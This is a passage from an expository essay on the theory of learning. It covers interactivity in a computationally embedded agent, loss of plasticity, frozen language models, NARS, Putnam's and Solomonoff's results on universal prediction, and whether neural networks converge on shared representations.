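In most models of a big world, the modeller chooses a limit on the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, derive the limit from the agent being part of its world. Their world consists of cells that all follow the same rule, and each cell's next state depends only on a few cells around it. The world must also be able to run any program. The Game of Life on an endless grid meets both conditions.

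The agent is a finite patch of this world. It takes inputs from the cells at its edge, updates its internal state, and produces outputs. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the inputs come through all of that edge, the patch is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that sees only part of its environment. The patch can be any finite size, but the world around it has no limit.

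They then propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour from nothing, over some number of steps, minus the length of the shortest program that produces the same behaviour when given the agent's past behaviour. Behaviour includes both inputs and outputs. An agent that outputs only zeros scores almost nothing, because a very short program can produce zeros without knowing the past. An agent that tosses coins also scores almost nothing, because its past tosses don't help to produce the next ones. An agent scores well only if its behaviour is complicated but predictable from its past.

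Their first theorem is that the highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity. For the upper limit, they argue that an agent can't generate behaviour much more complicated than itself. For the lower limit, they describe an agent that stores part of its history, tries out possible futures by brute force, and chooses the output that scores best. The first argument is most convincing when the agent generates everything it experiences. But inputs also count as behaviour, so a complicated world might give a small agent behaviour more complicated than the agent itself.

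According to the second theorem, an agent that maximises interactivity does worse if it stops learning. In one part of the proof, "stops learning" means that the agent's internal state never changes again, which is a very strict definition. Suppose a machine repeats the same random string of 1,000 bits. Its internal state has to keep changing to track its place in the string. Producing its next 1,000 bits without access to its past output takes a program of about 1,000 bits, but a very short program can copy them from that output. The machine therefore has an interactivity of nearly 1,000 bits, close to the most its memory allows, without learning anything in the ordinary sense.

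### Rewarding change

No program can find the shortest program in every case, so Lewandowski and colleagues also give a practical version of interactivity based on prediction errors. The agent learns to predict its own future inputs and outputs. At each point, one copy of its predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning for the next few steps. The agent's score is the total squared error of the frozen copy minus that of the learning copy.

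Suppose we score the commuter this way when her bus moves from 8:12 to 8:30. Over the next five mornings, a frozen prediction of 8:12 is off by 18 minutes each time, so its squared errors total 1,620. If she instead halves her error each morning, her errors are 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 and about 1.1 minutes, and their squares total about 432. The difference, about 1,188, is her score. Once she predicts 8:30 correctly, a frozen copy of her prediction is just as good as one that keeps learning, so her score falls to zero. To keep it above zero, she has to keep finding buses that she can't yet predict but could learn to.

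If the agent's predictor stops learning, its score is zero by definition, because the two copies are then identical. If the agent's policy stops changing instead, the predictor may learn everything about the resulting behaviour, after which further learning gives no advantage. Stopping is therefore suboptimal for this agent, as the theorem holds, but only because the objective rewards the difference that further learning makes. The theorem doesn't show that a commuter who just wants to be at work by nine should keep learning.

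Lewandowski and colleagues also speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour with that level or less, including behaviour that earns ordinary rewards. If so, interactivity would be a useful test of learning algorithms even for people with no interest in maximising it. The researchers have not yet tested this in an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

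Their experiment has no external world. The agent observes only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and produces the next action. A neural network of up to four layers chooses the actions, and a simple linear predictor tries to forecast them. In one version of the network, every layer is linear, meaning each output is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. The other version is nonlinear because it uses ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into zero.

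The linear network sustained its interactivity. Its actions formed a changing wave that a fixed predictor could follow briefly, but only one that kept learning could follow for long. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. Making the linear network deeper raised its interactivity a lot, while making it wider raised it only slightly.

A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, so the network with the smaller range of behaviours did better. A learner's range of behaviours is evidently different from its ability to keep learning. But we shouldn't conclude much about nonlinear networks in general. Lewandowski and colleagues explain that their method looks ten steps ahead, so training a four-layer network is like training one with 40 layers, and the resulting instability may account for part of the difference.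 The linear predictor may also have suited the linear network better.

### Learners that wear out

The collapse resembles a problem called loss of plasticity, in which a network's earlier learning gradually makes it worse at learning new things. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained standard networks on long series of image-recognition tasks and on reinforcement learning problems, and found that the networks eventually learned no better than shallow ones. They prevented this with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values.

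Researchers have since found other ways to keep networks plastic. Lewandowski and colleagues cite two of their own 2025 papers, one on controlling how strongly each layer can stretch its inputs and one on building layers from sine and cosine waves. They also report that linear methods don't lose plasticity. So loss of plasticity is a weakness of standard networks and training methods, and doesn't show that learning has to end.

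Catastrophic forgetting is the opposite problem, in which new learning destroys useful abilities the network already had. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out that some apparent cures create other problems. An agent that stops updating won't forget, but it can't learn anything new either. An agent that keeps a separate model for every task or replays its whole past needs ever more storage or computation. They also describe a "stability gap", a sharp but temporary drop in performance on old tasks while the agent adjusts to something new.

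These failures complicate the idea that convergence is a sign of truth. A network that has stopped changing its answers may have found the right ones or lost the ability to find better ones, and nobody can tell which by watching it settle. A simple test is to train a fresh network on the same recent data and see whether it does better.

### Games with an answer

Some tasks have an endpoint. In noughts and crosses, a player can learn a strategy that never loses, and further practice will not improve on it against a perfect opponent. If the commuter's bus keeps the same timetable and she remembers it, she has also finished learning it.

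Abel and colleagues give Go as an example of a task that an agent can stop learning once it has mastered it. Go has fixed rules and a finite board, so perfect strategies exist. But it also has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many for any computer to list with the best move for each. Unless a perfect strategy happens to have a short description, Go is a big world, even though it is closed and unchanging. A program that stops learning Go has probably become good enough for its designers without finding a perfect strategy.

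### Frozen models

Developers usually train a large language model on text, then fix its weights and release it. Hundreds of millions of people now use such models for a wide variety of tasks, many of which the developers never thought of. Their usefulness is probably the best practical evidence against the idea that a learner in a big world must never stop learning. These models would refute the big world hypothesis if it meant that a learner with fixed weights had to be useless outside a few closed tasks.

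The hypothesis says only that a small agent can't hold the best policy. It could still hold a very good one. A language model with fixed weights can also change its behaviour within a conversation, for example by picking up a new word or correcting a mistake, because its answers depend on everything earlier in that conversation. Similarly, the commuter's estimate changes even though her rule of going by the last five arrivals doesn't. But the rule keeps nothing from before those five mornings, and a frozen model on its own keeps nothing from a conversation that is no longer in its input.

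Developers also replace their models. Suppose a bus comes a minute later every month, and the company prints timetables that are correct on the day they appear. If it prints one every year, the timetable will be 6 minutes out on average and 12 minutes out by the end. If it prints one every month, the timetable will be half a minute out on average. The company keeps learning even though each timetable is frozen. The harm done by freezing a model therefore depends on how fast the world changes compared with how often developers train a new one.

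*Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual. It says the usual practice, which it calls "train-then-fix", treats deployment as a series of separate problems, each with its own end. It recommends that agents keep learning when they get feedback during use and no policy they can reach is optimal, and accepts that the best learner can stop in other cases. The recommendation is sensible under those conditions, although it assumes that an agent can keep learning without forgetting or losing plasticity.

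*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes a possible future in which agents would not need to learn after training. If the platonic representation hypothesis is right that neural networks are converging on a shared model of reality, agents trained in a rich enough set of simulated worlds might transfer to the real one automatically. If the world stays too big for that, agents will have to keep deciding what to remember and forget.

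### What agents can do in 2026

Meinert and colleagues write that developers still commonly train deep-learning systems in a separate phase, then deploy them with fixed parameters. They list ten properties they want in an agent that learns throughout its life. For example, it should learn without being told when the task changes, keep within fixed limits on memory and computation, and remember early events for as long as they matter. Existing methods may achieve one or several of these properties, but they know of no published evaluation in which a single agent has shown all ten.

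The arguments for endless learning apply to many of the problems that people want machines to solve, but the machines that work best mostly stop changing their weights before anyone uses them. Five of the nine people who drew up the list work for one company, FractalBrain, and they call the list "opinionated". They also say that an agent might learn continually without having all ten properties, so the missing evaluation doesn't show that no machine can learn continually.

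Many experiments also make continual learning easier than it would be in practice. Researchers often return the agent to its starting point after each attempt, or tell it which task it is facing. Some run an agent through its whole lifetime, adjust settings such as the step size, and start again with the values that worked best. Those values have then been chosen to suit changes that the agent would not yet have encountered in practice.

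## In what sense is learning non-algorithmic?

People who deny that learning follows an algorithm may be making any of four claims. Three of them can be true of a program that runs on an ordinary computer.

| What the denial might mean | Could it be true of an ordinary program? |
|---|---|
| The learner has no method for the kind of problem it is solving | Yes |
| The learner never reaches a point where it stops with a final answer | Yes |
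| No single method learns every pattern | Yes, and it is true of every program |
| No exact instructions could produce what the learner does | No |

Wang says that NARS has no methods for particular kinds of problem and never reaches a final answer. He accepts that exact instructions produce its behaviour, since he wrote them.

### Solving a problem without a method for it

*Case-by-Case Problem Solving* (Wang, 2009) distinguishes a kind of problem from a single case of it. "Put any list of numbers in order" is a kind of problem, and "put 3, 2, 4, 1 in order" is a case. Programmers normally find an algorithm for the kind, and the computer then applies it to each case. But people in daily life usually face only the case, and they may have no usable algorithm for the kind, because none exists, nobody has found one, they don't know it, or it would take too long to run. Wang wants NARS to work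 directly on the case in front of it, with whatever knowledge and time it has.

NARS repeats one short cycle. It picks a concept, then a task and a belief stored under that concept, with higher-priority items more likely to be picked. It applies whichever inference rule fits the pair, stores the conclusions, adjusts the priorities, and reports an answer if it is better than any found before.

Suppose someone asks NARS whether the thing on the lawn can fly. It already believes that the thing is a raven, that ravens are birds and that birds fly. If it has recently been answering questions about birds, these beliefs have high priority and it will probably find the answer in a few steps. If it has been answering questions about colours, it may spend those steps working out what else is black. Nobody gave it a procedure for deciding what can fly. If asked again later, it may take a different route,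 and it will usually be quicker because it has kept some of its earlier conclusions.

Wang, in *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, explains how tasks share the system's time. Each task has a priority *u* and a durability *d*, both of which are usually between 0 and 1. In each unit of time, the priority shrinks to *d* times its previous value. If nothing else changes it, the total time that the task can expect is proportional to

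*u* / (−ln *d*).

An urgent question might have a priority of 0.8 and a durability of 0.5, while a less urgent one has 0.4 and 0.9. The urgent question gets twice as much time at first, but the less urgent one gets more than three times as much in total (3.80 against 1.15). In practice, NARS re-evaluates both numbers every time it works on a task. NARS may give its time to other tasks before it finds any answer to a question. A subquestion can also stay in the system after the question it came from is gone, which Wang thinks is useful because later questions may need the same answer.

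### The question and the rest of the input

Wang and Li claim that these small steps don't amount to an algorithm for the whole task. This seems to conflict with Wang's statement that the design of NARS is a function from its experience to the state of its memory. Wang reconciles the two by describing the system on three scales. A single step is a computation that takes the current memory and produces a slightly different one. The system's whole life is also a computation, from all its input to all its output. In between, going from a particular question to its answer is not a computation, because the same question can get different answers. Wang repeats in *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning* that NARS is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, over its whole life.

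This is consistent, but it sets a very low bar for calling the middle scale non-computational. The commuter's answers about her bus also differ between March and October, yet a fixed rule could produce both from the question and her notebook. Similarly, we can treat the contents of NARS's memory as part of the input to each question.

A randomised algorithm may treat the same problem differently each time, and an anytime algorithm, which always has some answer ready and improves it while it runs, gives different answers under different deadlines. Wang says that both become ordinary algorithms if we count the random choice or the deadline as an extra input. He thinks this can't be done for NARS because it doesn't choose from a set of existing algorithms. But NARS doesn't need such a set, because its working cycle exists before any question arrives and, together with the memory, the timing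 of later inputs and any random choices, determines what happens to every question. Wang also says that NARS's random selection is only a way of dividing time unevenly, and that a programmer could replace it with a deterministic one.

Wang has a better answer to a related objection, that NARS must follow some algorithm each time because one could write down the steps it took. He rightly replies that such a record exists only after the problem has been solved, and that nobody can reuse it as a method because the next occurrence of the problem may go differently.

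Learning in NARS is non-algorithmic only in the sense that NARS has no procedure that anyone designed for, or has shown to be correct for, the kind of problem it is working on. An engineer can predict how long a sorting program will take on a list of a given length, but can't predict how long NARS will take to answer a question without knowing what else is in its memory and what other questions will arrive. Wang admits that NARS may solve one problem well and fail on a similar one. He also says that if we have a suitable algorithm and the resources to run it, we should use it.

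In *Solving a Problem With or Without a Program* (2013), Wang argues that this way of working can give a machine human-like creativity. It allows results that the designer didn't foresee, but so does a program that tries things at random. The quality of the results depends on how well the priorities lead the system to useful beliefs, and that needs testing. Other machine learning also avoids having a programmer solve the problem, but it usually finds a procedure for the whole kind of problem first and then applies it. Wang wants to merge these two stages.

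### Right without knowing it

For some problems, no algorithm can always give the correct answer and stop, yet a program can still reach the correct answer in every case. The best-known example is deciding whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. But Wang describes a trial-and-error procedure, taken from Peter Kugel, that starts with the answer "no" and then runs the program. If the program finishes, the procedure changes its answer to "yes". It changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always correct.

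A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, such as 6, which is 1 + 2 + 3. A program could check the odd numbers in order and stop if it finds a perfect one. Mathematicians have never found an odd perfect number, and they have proved that any that exist must be larger than 10¹⁵⁰⁰. The trial-and-error procedure will therefore keep answering "no" for as long as anyone is likely to run it. That answer may have been correct from the start, but we could never confirm this by watching the procedure.

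Gold and Putnam each published a general theory of such procedures in 1965. A program computes an answer in the limit if, like Gold's successful learners, it eventually settles on the right guess, even if nothing indicates that it has done so. For quantities such as probabilities, the guesses need only converge to the right value. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares such a program to an anytime algorithm, because we can stop it at any time and take a preliminary answer.

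Some questions can't be answered even with unlimited time and any number of guesses. The commuter can answer "Will the bus ever be late?" in the limit by saying "no" until it is. But suppose she wants to know whether it will be late infinitely often, and a hostile dispatcher can read her guesses. Whenever she says the bus will eventually stop being late, he sends a late one, then sends punctual ones until she says it again. If she always says it again, the bus is late infinitely often and she keeps giving the wrong answer. If she eventually stops saying it, the bus is punctual from then on and she is wrong for ever. Gold's teacher used the same trick to stop a learner from settling on a set of numbers.

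Wang's definition requires an algorithm to finish, so he doesn't count the trial-and-error procedure as one, although an ordinary computer can run it. In *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, his main objection to the Turing machine as a model of learning is that it starts every problem from the same initial state, so it keeps no memory of the last one, and that it stops in a final state fixed in advance. Its rules for getting from one state to the next are not his main concern. A learner does need memory between problems. But programmers have long written programs that keep records and run until someone switches them off, such as the one that controls a lift, and they call the rules in those programs algorithms.

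Failing to stop is also different from failing to settle on an answer. The trial-and-error procedure settles on a correct answer, so a realist can accept it. Wang does not expect NARS to settle in this way. But even a simple algorithm can fail to settle, such as one that alternates between printing 0 and 1 forever.

### A dispatcher who knows your method

Putnam's argument against a universal learning algorithm began as a criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam treated such a theory as a design for a learning machine. He thought the machine should use a method that a computer could carry out and that could learn any pattern a computer could generate. In 1963 he proved that no method meets both conditions. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a much shorter proof.

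It is easiest to see with the commuter's rule for forecasting a punctual bus, which was

(punctual mornings so far + ½) / (mornings so far + 1).

Suppose the dispatcher knows this rule. He makes the bus late whenever she gives it more than a 50 per cent chance of being on time, and otherwise sends it on time. On the first morning her forecast is 50 per cent, so the bus is on time. Her forecast rises to 75 per cent and the bus is late. It falls back to 50 per cent and the bus is on time, then rises to 62.5 per cent and the bus is late again. The bus will be on time every other morning for ever, which is a simple pattern, but her forecasts will never reflect it. Over 1,000 mornings her penalties will add up to about 1,005 bits, slightly more than if she had always said "50 per cent".

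She could improve her method by having it check for alternation. The dispatcher would then work out what the new method predicts and send the buses to which it gives a lower probability. He can do this against any method that a computer can carry out, by running it and then producing an outcome to which it gives a probability of 50 per cent or less. Since he follows exact instructions, the resulting sequence is computable, but the method never gives the outcome that occurs a probability above 50 per cent, so it fails to learn a computable pattern.

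The dispatcher has to run the learner's whole method to decide about each bus, which a real dispatcher is unlikely to do. The theorem rules out a single method that succeeds however much computing goes into the pattern, but it allows methods that succeed when that computing is limited. For example, a program can learn every sequence whose next entry takes at most a million steps to work out, provided that the program is allowed far more steps than that. It gives a weight to every such sequence, much as Solomonoff does for all programs.

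Putnam contrasted a learning machine with scientists, who can keep a hypothesis until it fails and then switch to another that somebody has proposed. This method will find any computable pattern that someone eventually proposes. But if a computer could carry out the whole procedure, including proposing the hypotheses, the theorem would apply to it too, and the dispatcher could defeat it.

### Escaping by becoming uncomputable

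Solomonoff's predictor converges on every computable sequence, so by Putnam's theorem no computer can run it. Sterkenburg explains where this uncomputability arises and why attempts to avoid it fail.

He begins by seeking only a method that does about as well as any computable forecaster, whatever happens, which is a more modest aim than learning every pattern. A weighted mixture of all the computable forecasters would achieve this, for the same reason that the commuter's regret stayed low when she combined her forecasters. If a forecaster starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture's penalty can never exceed that forecaster's by more than 10 bits.

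But the mixture isn't a computable forecaster. If it were, the dispatcher could run it each morning and choose an outcome to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The mixture would then lose at least one bit every morning, while a forecaster who knew the dispatcher's rule would lose nothing, and the gap between their losses would soon pass any fixed limit. The practical obstacle is listing the forecasters. Some programs produce forecasts for a million mornings and then get stuck, and no algorithm can pick out exactly the ones that never will.

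Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin avoided this obstacle by including the programs that get stuck, since it is easy to list all programs. A computer can run them side by side, each a little longer every round, and when a program's output matches a sequence, add that program's weight to the sequence's total. The totals only go up and approach the right values from below, although we never know how much they will still rise. Levin's version of the class contains its own universal mixture, so the dispatcher seems to have lost.

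However, the learner needs forecasts, and a forecast is one total divided by another. Both totals can only rise as the computer finds more programs, but their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the programs found so far that match the record have a total weight of 0.40, and those among them that predict a punctual bus have a total weight of 0.30. The forecast for a punctual bus is 75 per cent. If the computer then finds another program that matches the record but predicts a late bus, with a weight of 0.20, the forecast drops to 50 per cent. The next discovery may raise it again.

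Sterkenburg proves that this can't be repaired. Suppose a computer could approach the forecasts from below, with estimates that only rise. The dispatcher would send punctual buses until the estimate for another punctual bus passed 50 per cent, and then send a late one. The estimate would eventually pass 50 per cent, because the predictor is sure to learn a sequence that is punctual from some point on. The true forecast would then also be above 50 per cent, since the estimates never exceed it. By repeating this, the dispatcher would produce a computable sequence that the predictor keeps getting wrong, although it is supposed to learn every such sequence.

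Solomonoff's forecasts are therefore computable only in the limit, but a forecast for tomorrow has to be ready by tomorrow. If a computable rule decides when to stop improving the estimate and use it, the resulting method is computable and fails by Putnam's argument. Without such a rule, a computer can't carry out the method. Admitting all forecasters that are computable in the limit doesn't help either, because the same argument applies one level up, and at every level above that.

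*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) examines an agent that combines Solomonoff's predictions with a rule for choosing the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The standard version of this agent isn't computable, even in the limit, but the paper gives a modified version that is computable in the limit.

Some people see Solomonoff's method as the best compromise, since it is nearly computable and nearly universal. Sterkenburg points out that one could equally well say it is neither, and he concludes that there is no universal prediction method. That seems right if a method must be something one can carry out. The theorem about the method's errors still holds, but it describes an ideal that no learner can follow exactly.

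### Too much to be certain about

Putnam also wanted a learning machine to be able to express the hypotheses of science, which requires at least the language of arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that this requirement can make the learner's initial probabilities impossible to compute. They start with a framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, in which the learner gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. If arithmetic could define these probabilities, it could also define arithmetical truth as "has a probability of 1". The logician Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic can't define arithmetical truth, so the probabilities can't be defined in the language of arithmetic, let alone calculated by a computer.

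Mercier and colleagues then try a weaker framework based on what can be proved, and find probabilities that are definable but still not computable. Requiring probability 1 for every sentence the standard axioms prove and 0 for every sentence they refute is enough to make the probabilities uncomputable. If a program could calculate them to within 0.25, it would return at least 0.75 for the provable sentences and at most 0.25 for the refutable ones. It could then always tell the two apart, which logicians have shown no program can do.

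A learner on an ordinary computer must therefore leave some of the consequences of its beliefs unrecognised. NARS routinely does this, because it considers only a few beliefs at a time and allows them to conflict. This is a good reason not to make perfect consistency a condition of learning, but Putnam's theorem still applies to NARS. Its expectations are computable, so for any way of having it forecast a stream of events, some computable stream will defeat it. If human learning is computable, the theorem applies to people too, so it separates people from machines only if people can do something that no program can.

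### Uses for an engine block

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that people can, and so can every other organism. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), they consider the uses of an object such as an engine block. Besides its use in a car, it can serve as a paperweight or a tractor chassis, and its corners can crack coconuts. What it is good for depends on who has it and what they want. Knowing that it makes a good paperweight doesn't tell anyone that it would also open coconuts. Roli and his colleagues conclude that nobody can list all the uses in advance or give a rule that generates them.

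They then argue that an algorithm can work only with possibilities that someone has defined beforehand. If so, a machine can't discover genuinely new uses, whereas organisms do so all the time. On this view, learning isn't algorithmic in the strongest sense, and no system that consists of algorithms can achieve artificial general intelligence.

The claim about lists is plausible, but the conclusion about machines doesn't follow from it. No program can list all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else, yet programs regularly prove theorems that nobody had thought of. Similarly, a robot doesn't need a complete list of uses to find a new one. It could drop a coconut on every object in the workshop and see which ones break it. It would find that the engine block works, even if no programmer had ever connected engines with coconuts.

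Roli and his colleagues could point out that the programmer still had to define what the robot can sense and do. But defining a range of possibilities doesn't mean foreseeing what is in it. A camera that takes black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 dots can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different pictures, and the manufacturer that fixed this range has seen almost none of them. People have a fixed set of nerve endings too, and they still find new uses for things.

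Every algorithm may well miss some uses, just as every computable predictor misses some patterns. But to separate organisms from machines, the argument needs the much stronger claim that organisms find uses that every algorithm would miss. Some program could find any particular use that a person has found, and each person also misses a great many uses, including most of those that other people have thought of.

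### Deciding what matters

Jaeger, Anna Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* that a learner has to decide what is relevant to a problem before it can reason about it. The commuter doesn't consider the price of copper or the driver's shoe size when she predicts her bus. In chess, the rules determine what is relevant, but in ordinary life the number of things that might matter has no clear limit. If she used a rule to pick out the relevant facts, she would have to know that the rule suited her situation, and might need another rule to choose it. Jaeger and his colleagues hold that organisms avoid this regress because they have to keep themselves alive, so some things matter to them before they start reasoning. They think that even bacteria can pick out what is relevant, and that no algorithm can fully capture this ability.

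The regress is a real difficulty if a machine has to choose the relevant facts by examining all the facts. But it must stop somewhere in organisms too, and it can stop at a process that happens without a further judgement about whether it should. Setting priorities in NARS is such a process. The system follows its rule for setting them without checking whether the rule is relevant, often overlooks something important, and adjusts the priorities when results come in.

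Bacteria are a hard case for the argument. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so on average it moves towards food. A programmer can reproduce this rule in a few lines of code. Jaeger and his colleagues could fairly say that the program leaves out how the bacterium maintains itself and why food matters to it. That may be an important difference between organisms and machines, but it concerns why the bacterium has a goal, and doesn't show that exact instructions couldn't describe how it pursues that goal.

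### Would a simulation learn?

Critics of such arguments often appeal to the Church–Turing thesis. In its original form, the thesis holds that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person could do by following exact instructions with pencil and paper. That version can't settle the dispute, because Jaeger and his colleagues deny that organisms are following instructions. The critics need a physical version, which holds that a computer could simulate any physical process as accurately as we like. Sterkenburg calls the related view that nature is computable "hard to evaluate", and nobody has proved it.

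If the physical version is true, however, a sufficiently accurate simulation of the commuter, given the same inputs, would form expectations like hers. Small errors might grow until the simulation and the commuter disagreed about a particular bus, but two similar commuters would sometimes disagree too. If some events in her brain are truly random, the programmer can give the simulation a source of random numbers.

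The usual reply, that a simulation is only a description, works for storms and stomachs but is less convincing for learning. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, and a simulated stomach digests nothing. But a simulated calculator gives real sums, because we only want the answer from a calculator, whatever produces it. Learning, in the sense of a lasting change in what a system expects and does, is like the calculator in this respect. If a robot with a simulated brain got better at catching buses, it would really be at the stop on time. Someone could still argue that the robot has no experiences or doesn't care about the bus, but that is different from arguing that it hasn't learned.

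Wang rejects the kind of argument that Jaeger and Kauffman make. Philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus argued that machines can't think because thinking doesn't follow algorithms. Wang agrees that people don't follow algorithms when they solve particular problems, but says the same is true of NARS. He thinks the philosophers compared people at the level of problem solving with computers at the level of single instructions. He finds the claim that people follow no algorithm hard to justify at the level of neurons firing or of a whole life.

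It would also be hard to establish by observation that a person can do something no program can. Suppose someone repeatedly told us, correctly, which programs would eventually finish running. Her list of correct answers would always be finite, and a program containing the same list could have given the same answers. To conclude that no program could do what she was doing, we would need a well-supported theory of the brain that implied this, and present physics and biology do not provide one.

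## Do trained neural networks arrive at the same picture of the world?

Researchers can test whether different learners converge by training many neural networks separately and measuring how similar their internal representations are. Strong agreement between networks trained on very different data would favour the realist view that learning discovers a true description of the world.

Trained networks may agree because they represent the world accurately, but they may also agree because they learned from the same data or because engineers built them to the same design. A shared design can produce agreement by limiting what the networks are able to represent.

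### Ten nearest neighbours

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whether they learn from pictures or text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this view, pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and larger networks recover more of that world from them.

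A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. We can't compare two networks' lists directly, because the lists may differ in length and their numbers may stand for different things. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which inputs each network represents similarly. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language networks.

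Suppose one of the pictures shows a lighthouse. The researchers find the ten pictures whose lists are closest to the lighthouse's in the vision network, and the ten captions whose lists are closest to its caption's in the language network. If three of those captions belong to those pictures, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The score for the two networks is the average over all 1,024 pairs.

The better a language network was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision networks. But the score reached only about 0.16, meaning that the two networks shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain. They also compared 78 vision networks with one another and found that those that performed well on many tasks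 were more alike than the weak ones.

### Lighthouses and gulls

Huh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose lighthouses appear in one scene in 100, gulls in one in 50, and both together in one in 500. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only one scene in 5,000, so they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell things that occur together from things that don't. In the ideal case, it gives lighthouses and gulls a similarity equal to the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3, plus a constant.

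If every scene has exactly one picture and one caption, and neither loses any information, the ratio is the same whether we count pictures or captions. A network trained on pictures and another trained on captions will then learn the same similarities. In practice, learning which colours occur together in pictures produces roughly the same arrangement of colours as learning which colour words occur together in text, and both arrangements resemble the way people perceive colours.

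Huh and colleagues accept that two networks can't converge fully if their inputs contain different information. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a photograph. Huh and colleagues also expect convergence only from networks that do well at many tasks, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A network that only predicts protein structures might have little in common with one that only steers a car. Wang would expect this too, because the two networks have different goals.

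If the hypothesis is right, what the networks share comes from the world. But the theory is about how often the things the networks observe occur together, and a constructivist can accept that experience contains such regularities. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, suggests a similarly modest reading of the hypothesis, as a claim that the networks share a statistical model of whatever structure generates the observations.

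### Shuffling the captions

Similarity scores can rise even when networks have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways this happens in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Larger networks usually represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and some measures give higher scores to unrelated long lists than to unrelated short ones. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one means choosing the best of 768 scores. When the researchers simulated layers using random numbers, the best match improved as they added layers.

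To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, then recalculated the score, repeating the search for the best layers. They did this many times to find a threshold that scores from shuffled captions rarely exceed. If the real score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.20, because 0.60 is a fifth of the way from the threshold to perfect agreement, which is 1.

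The correction matters most for measures that compare all the inputs at once. One of these, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two networks' similarities between every pair of inputs. Before the correction, CKA scores rose steeply with the ability of the language network, with a correlation of 0.86. The correction lowered the correlation to 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues found no systematic increase with size. The nearest-neighbour score hardly changed, and its correlation stayed near 0.85.

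They conclude that capable networks increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbours, but not about how far apart the inputs are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's pupil. It is weaker than the original claim, because networks that agreed about every distance would also agree about neighbours.

### Fifteen million pictures

Even the agreement about neighbours may be rather coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours are often not very similar. The closest match to a red sports car might be a bus, and both networks may produce that match simply because the collection contains nothing better. In a collection of millions, the two networks might produce different but sensible matches, such as another car seen from the same angle for the vision network and a caption that mentions the same make for the language network.

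Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this with larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave*. A vision network and a language network scored 0.135 with 1,024 pairs but 0.008 with 15 million, which is about one shared neighbour for every 12 pictures. The lower score is still far above chance but shows very little agreement. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the fall.

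The agreement between pictures and text held steady only when Koepke and colleagues counted many more neighbours for each picture, always one per cent of the collection, or 150,000 in a collection of 15 million. The networks therefore group cars with cars and lighthouses with lighthouses, but differ in how they arrange the items within each group.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this. In another experiment, which used captions of up to 500 words, agreement stopped improving once captions reached somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Vision and language networks agreed 83 to 92 per cent as much as two vision networks did on a measure dominated by broad categories, but only 51 to 58 per cent as much on one that compares the whole ordering of distances.

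Koepke and colleagues compare the networks to animals with different senses. A tick perceives warmth and a bat perceives echoes, and what they perceive only partly overlaps. Von Glasersfeld would probably have liked the comparison, but the overlap still needs an explanation.

### Better captions

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language networks and found that the recent ones no longer fit the original trend. Among these, networks that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not agree more closely with vision networks.

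Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that poor captions may be hiding the trend. They tested 21 language networks on several sets of pictures. The correlation between a language network's knowledge and its agreement with a vision network was 0.46 with noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful, detailed captions written by people. When another network shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so length wasn't the main reason for the difference. They found no significant correlation between agreement and skill at mathematics problems, which depend less on knowing what things look like.

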